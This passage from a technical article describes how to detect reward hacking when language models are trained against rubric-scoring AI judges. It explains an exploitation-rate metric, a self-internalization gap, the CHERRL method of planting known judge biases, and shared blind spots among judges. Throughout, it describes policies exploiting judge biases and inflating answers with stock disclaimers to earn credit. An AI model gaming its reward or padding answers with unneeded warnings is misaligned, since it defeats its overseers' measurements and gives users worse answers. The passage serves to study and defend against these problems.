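The training score is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it can keep rising after the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose two better signals.

The exploitation rate is the share, described earlier, of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. For each criterion $k$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the judge has newly credited it since the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k$ be 1 if the whole panel rejects it. With weights $w_k$, the rate is

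$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

If the judge newly credits ten criteria worth 2 points each, and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 0.4. This is a cautious estimate because a criterion counts as exploited only if every panel member rejects it.

In the science runs, the rate rose from 63% to 75% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with GPT-OSS-120B. The medical runs showed the same contrast. Since the rate can start high, a steady rise is more informative than any fixed threshold. A developer who sees a steady rise should stop training and either replace the judge or tighten the criteria it gets wrong.

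The second signal, the self-internalization gap, needs no other judge. At each checkpoint, the developers put the rubric in the model's instructions and sample several answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers with the rubric and without it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is the average of

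$$\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}.$$

The gap is normally negative. At −0.3, each token is on average about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, what the model writes without the rubric becomes more like what it writes with it. If the gap stops closing or widens again, the model has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria.

The gap closely tracked the panel's scores in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising long after that point. But the benefit of stopping on time was modest. In medical runs with three model sizes, stopping at the gap's best value gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the highest, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the peak training score.

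Neither signal detects caveat inflation if the rubric rewards it. If a criterion gives credit for advice to consult a professional, a stock sentence meets it, so the panel agrees with the judge and the exploitation rate doesn't rise. A model also adds the sentence when this criterion is in its instructions, so learning to add it unprompted closes the gap. In the medical run with the strong judge, neither signal gave a reason to stop training. The exploitation rate stayed low and the gap kept closing until the end, but overall quality, rated without a rubric, fell by one point on a seven-point scale.

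### Planting a known fault

A developer can also check whether the monitoring works. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment in which researchers deliberately give the judge a known bias, train a policy, and locate the step at which the policy starts to exploit that bias. They can then check whether a detector identifies the same step. The paper's own detector is an AI agent that searches the training logs for the start of the exploitation.

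They analyze each bias by its discoverability and exploitability, roughly how easily a policy finds the bias and how much it can gain from exploiting it. A bias towards generic cautions would probably rate highly on both, since models already write such cautions and can add them to almost any answer.

To adapt the method, a developer could tell the judge to give 2 extra points to any answer with a stock disclaimer, train a small model, and record when each measurement first changes. If false alarms on clean prompts rise 100 steps before the no-rubric judges detect a problem, the developer knows to check false alarms most often. In a second run, the developer should plant the fault in the rubric instead, as a loose criterion that the judge applies correctly, because the exploitation rate would miss that fault. Neither run would show that the monitoring can detect a fault nobody thought to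 plant.

### Shared blind spots and human raters

Comparing models with each other can't reveal an error that they all make. Each member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, but scored only about 80 on a 100-point measure of agreement with human experts. The two figures come from different measures and different answers, so they can't be compared exactly. Still, the gap suggests that the panel members agree with each other partly because they make the same mistakes, a possibility that Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out.

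The problem is worse if the rubric is wrong. Suppose its author believes that every question about exercise warrants advice to see a doctor. The judge credits the advice, the panel agrees that it is there, and flag precision rises because the author also labelled those flags as advisable. Judges without the rubric might mark the advice as unnecessary, but language models trained on similarly cautious text may rate it as normal too.

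Before training, people other than the author should therefore label a flag as owed, advisable or unwarranted for each test prompt, without seeing the rubric. Each prompt needs several raters, especially near the advisable grade. When the physicians who helped build HealthBench labelled answers for hedging, their average agreement score was only 0.66. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.61 on the same theme. On complex responses, it scored 0.45 and the physicians scored 0.57. If raters split evenly on whether a prompt warrants a flag, the author should neither reward nor penalize the flag.

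Choosing which checkpoint to keep also requires human raters. They can compare answers from the trained and untrained models without knowing which is which, and mark any warning they would rather not have read. On prompts where the answer should correct the user, a rater can read the answer at normal speed and then say what the user should do differently. If the answer contains the correction but the rater can't say what it was, the answer has failed, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric.
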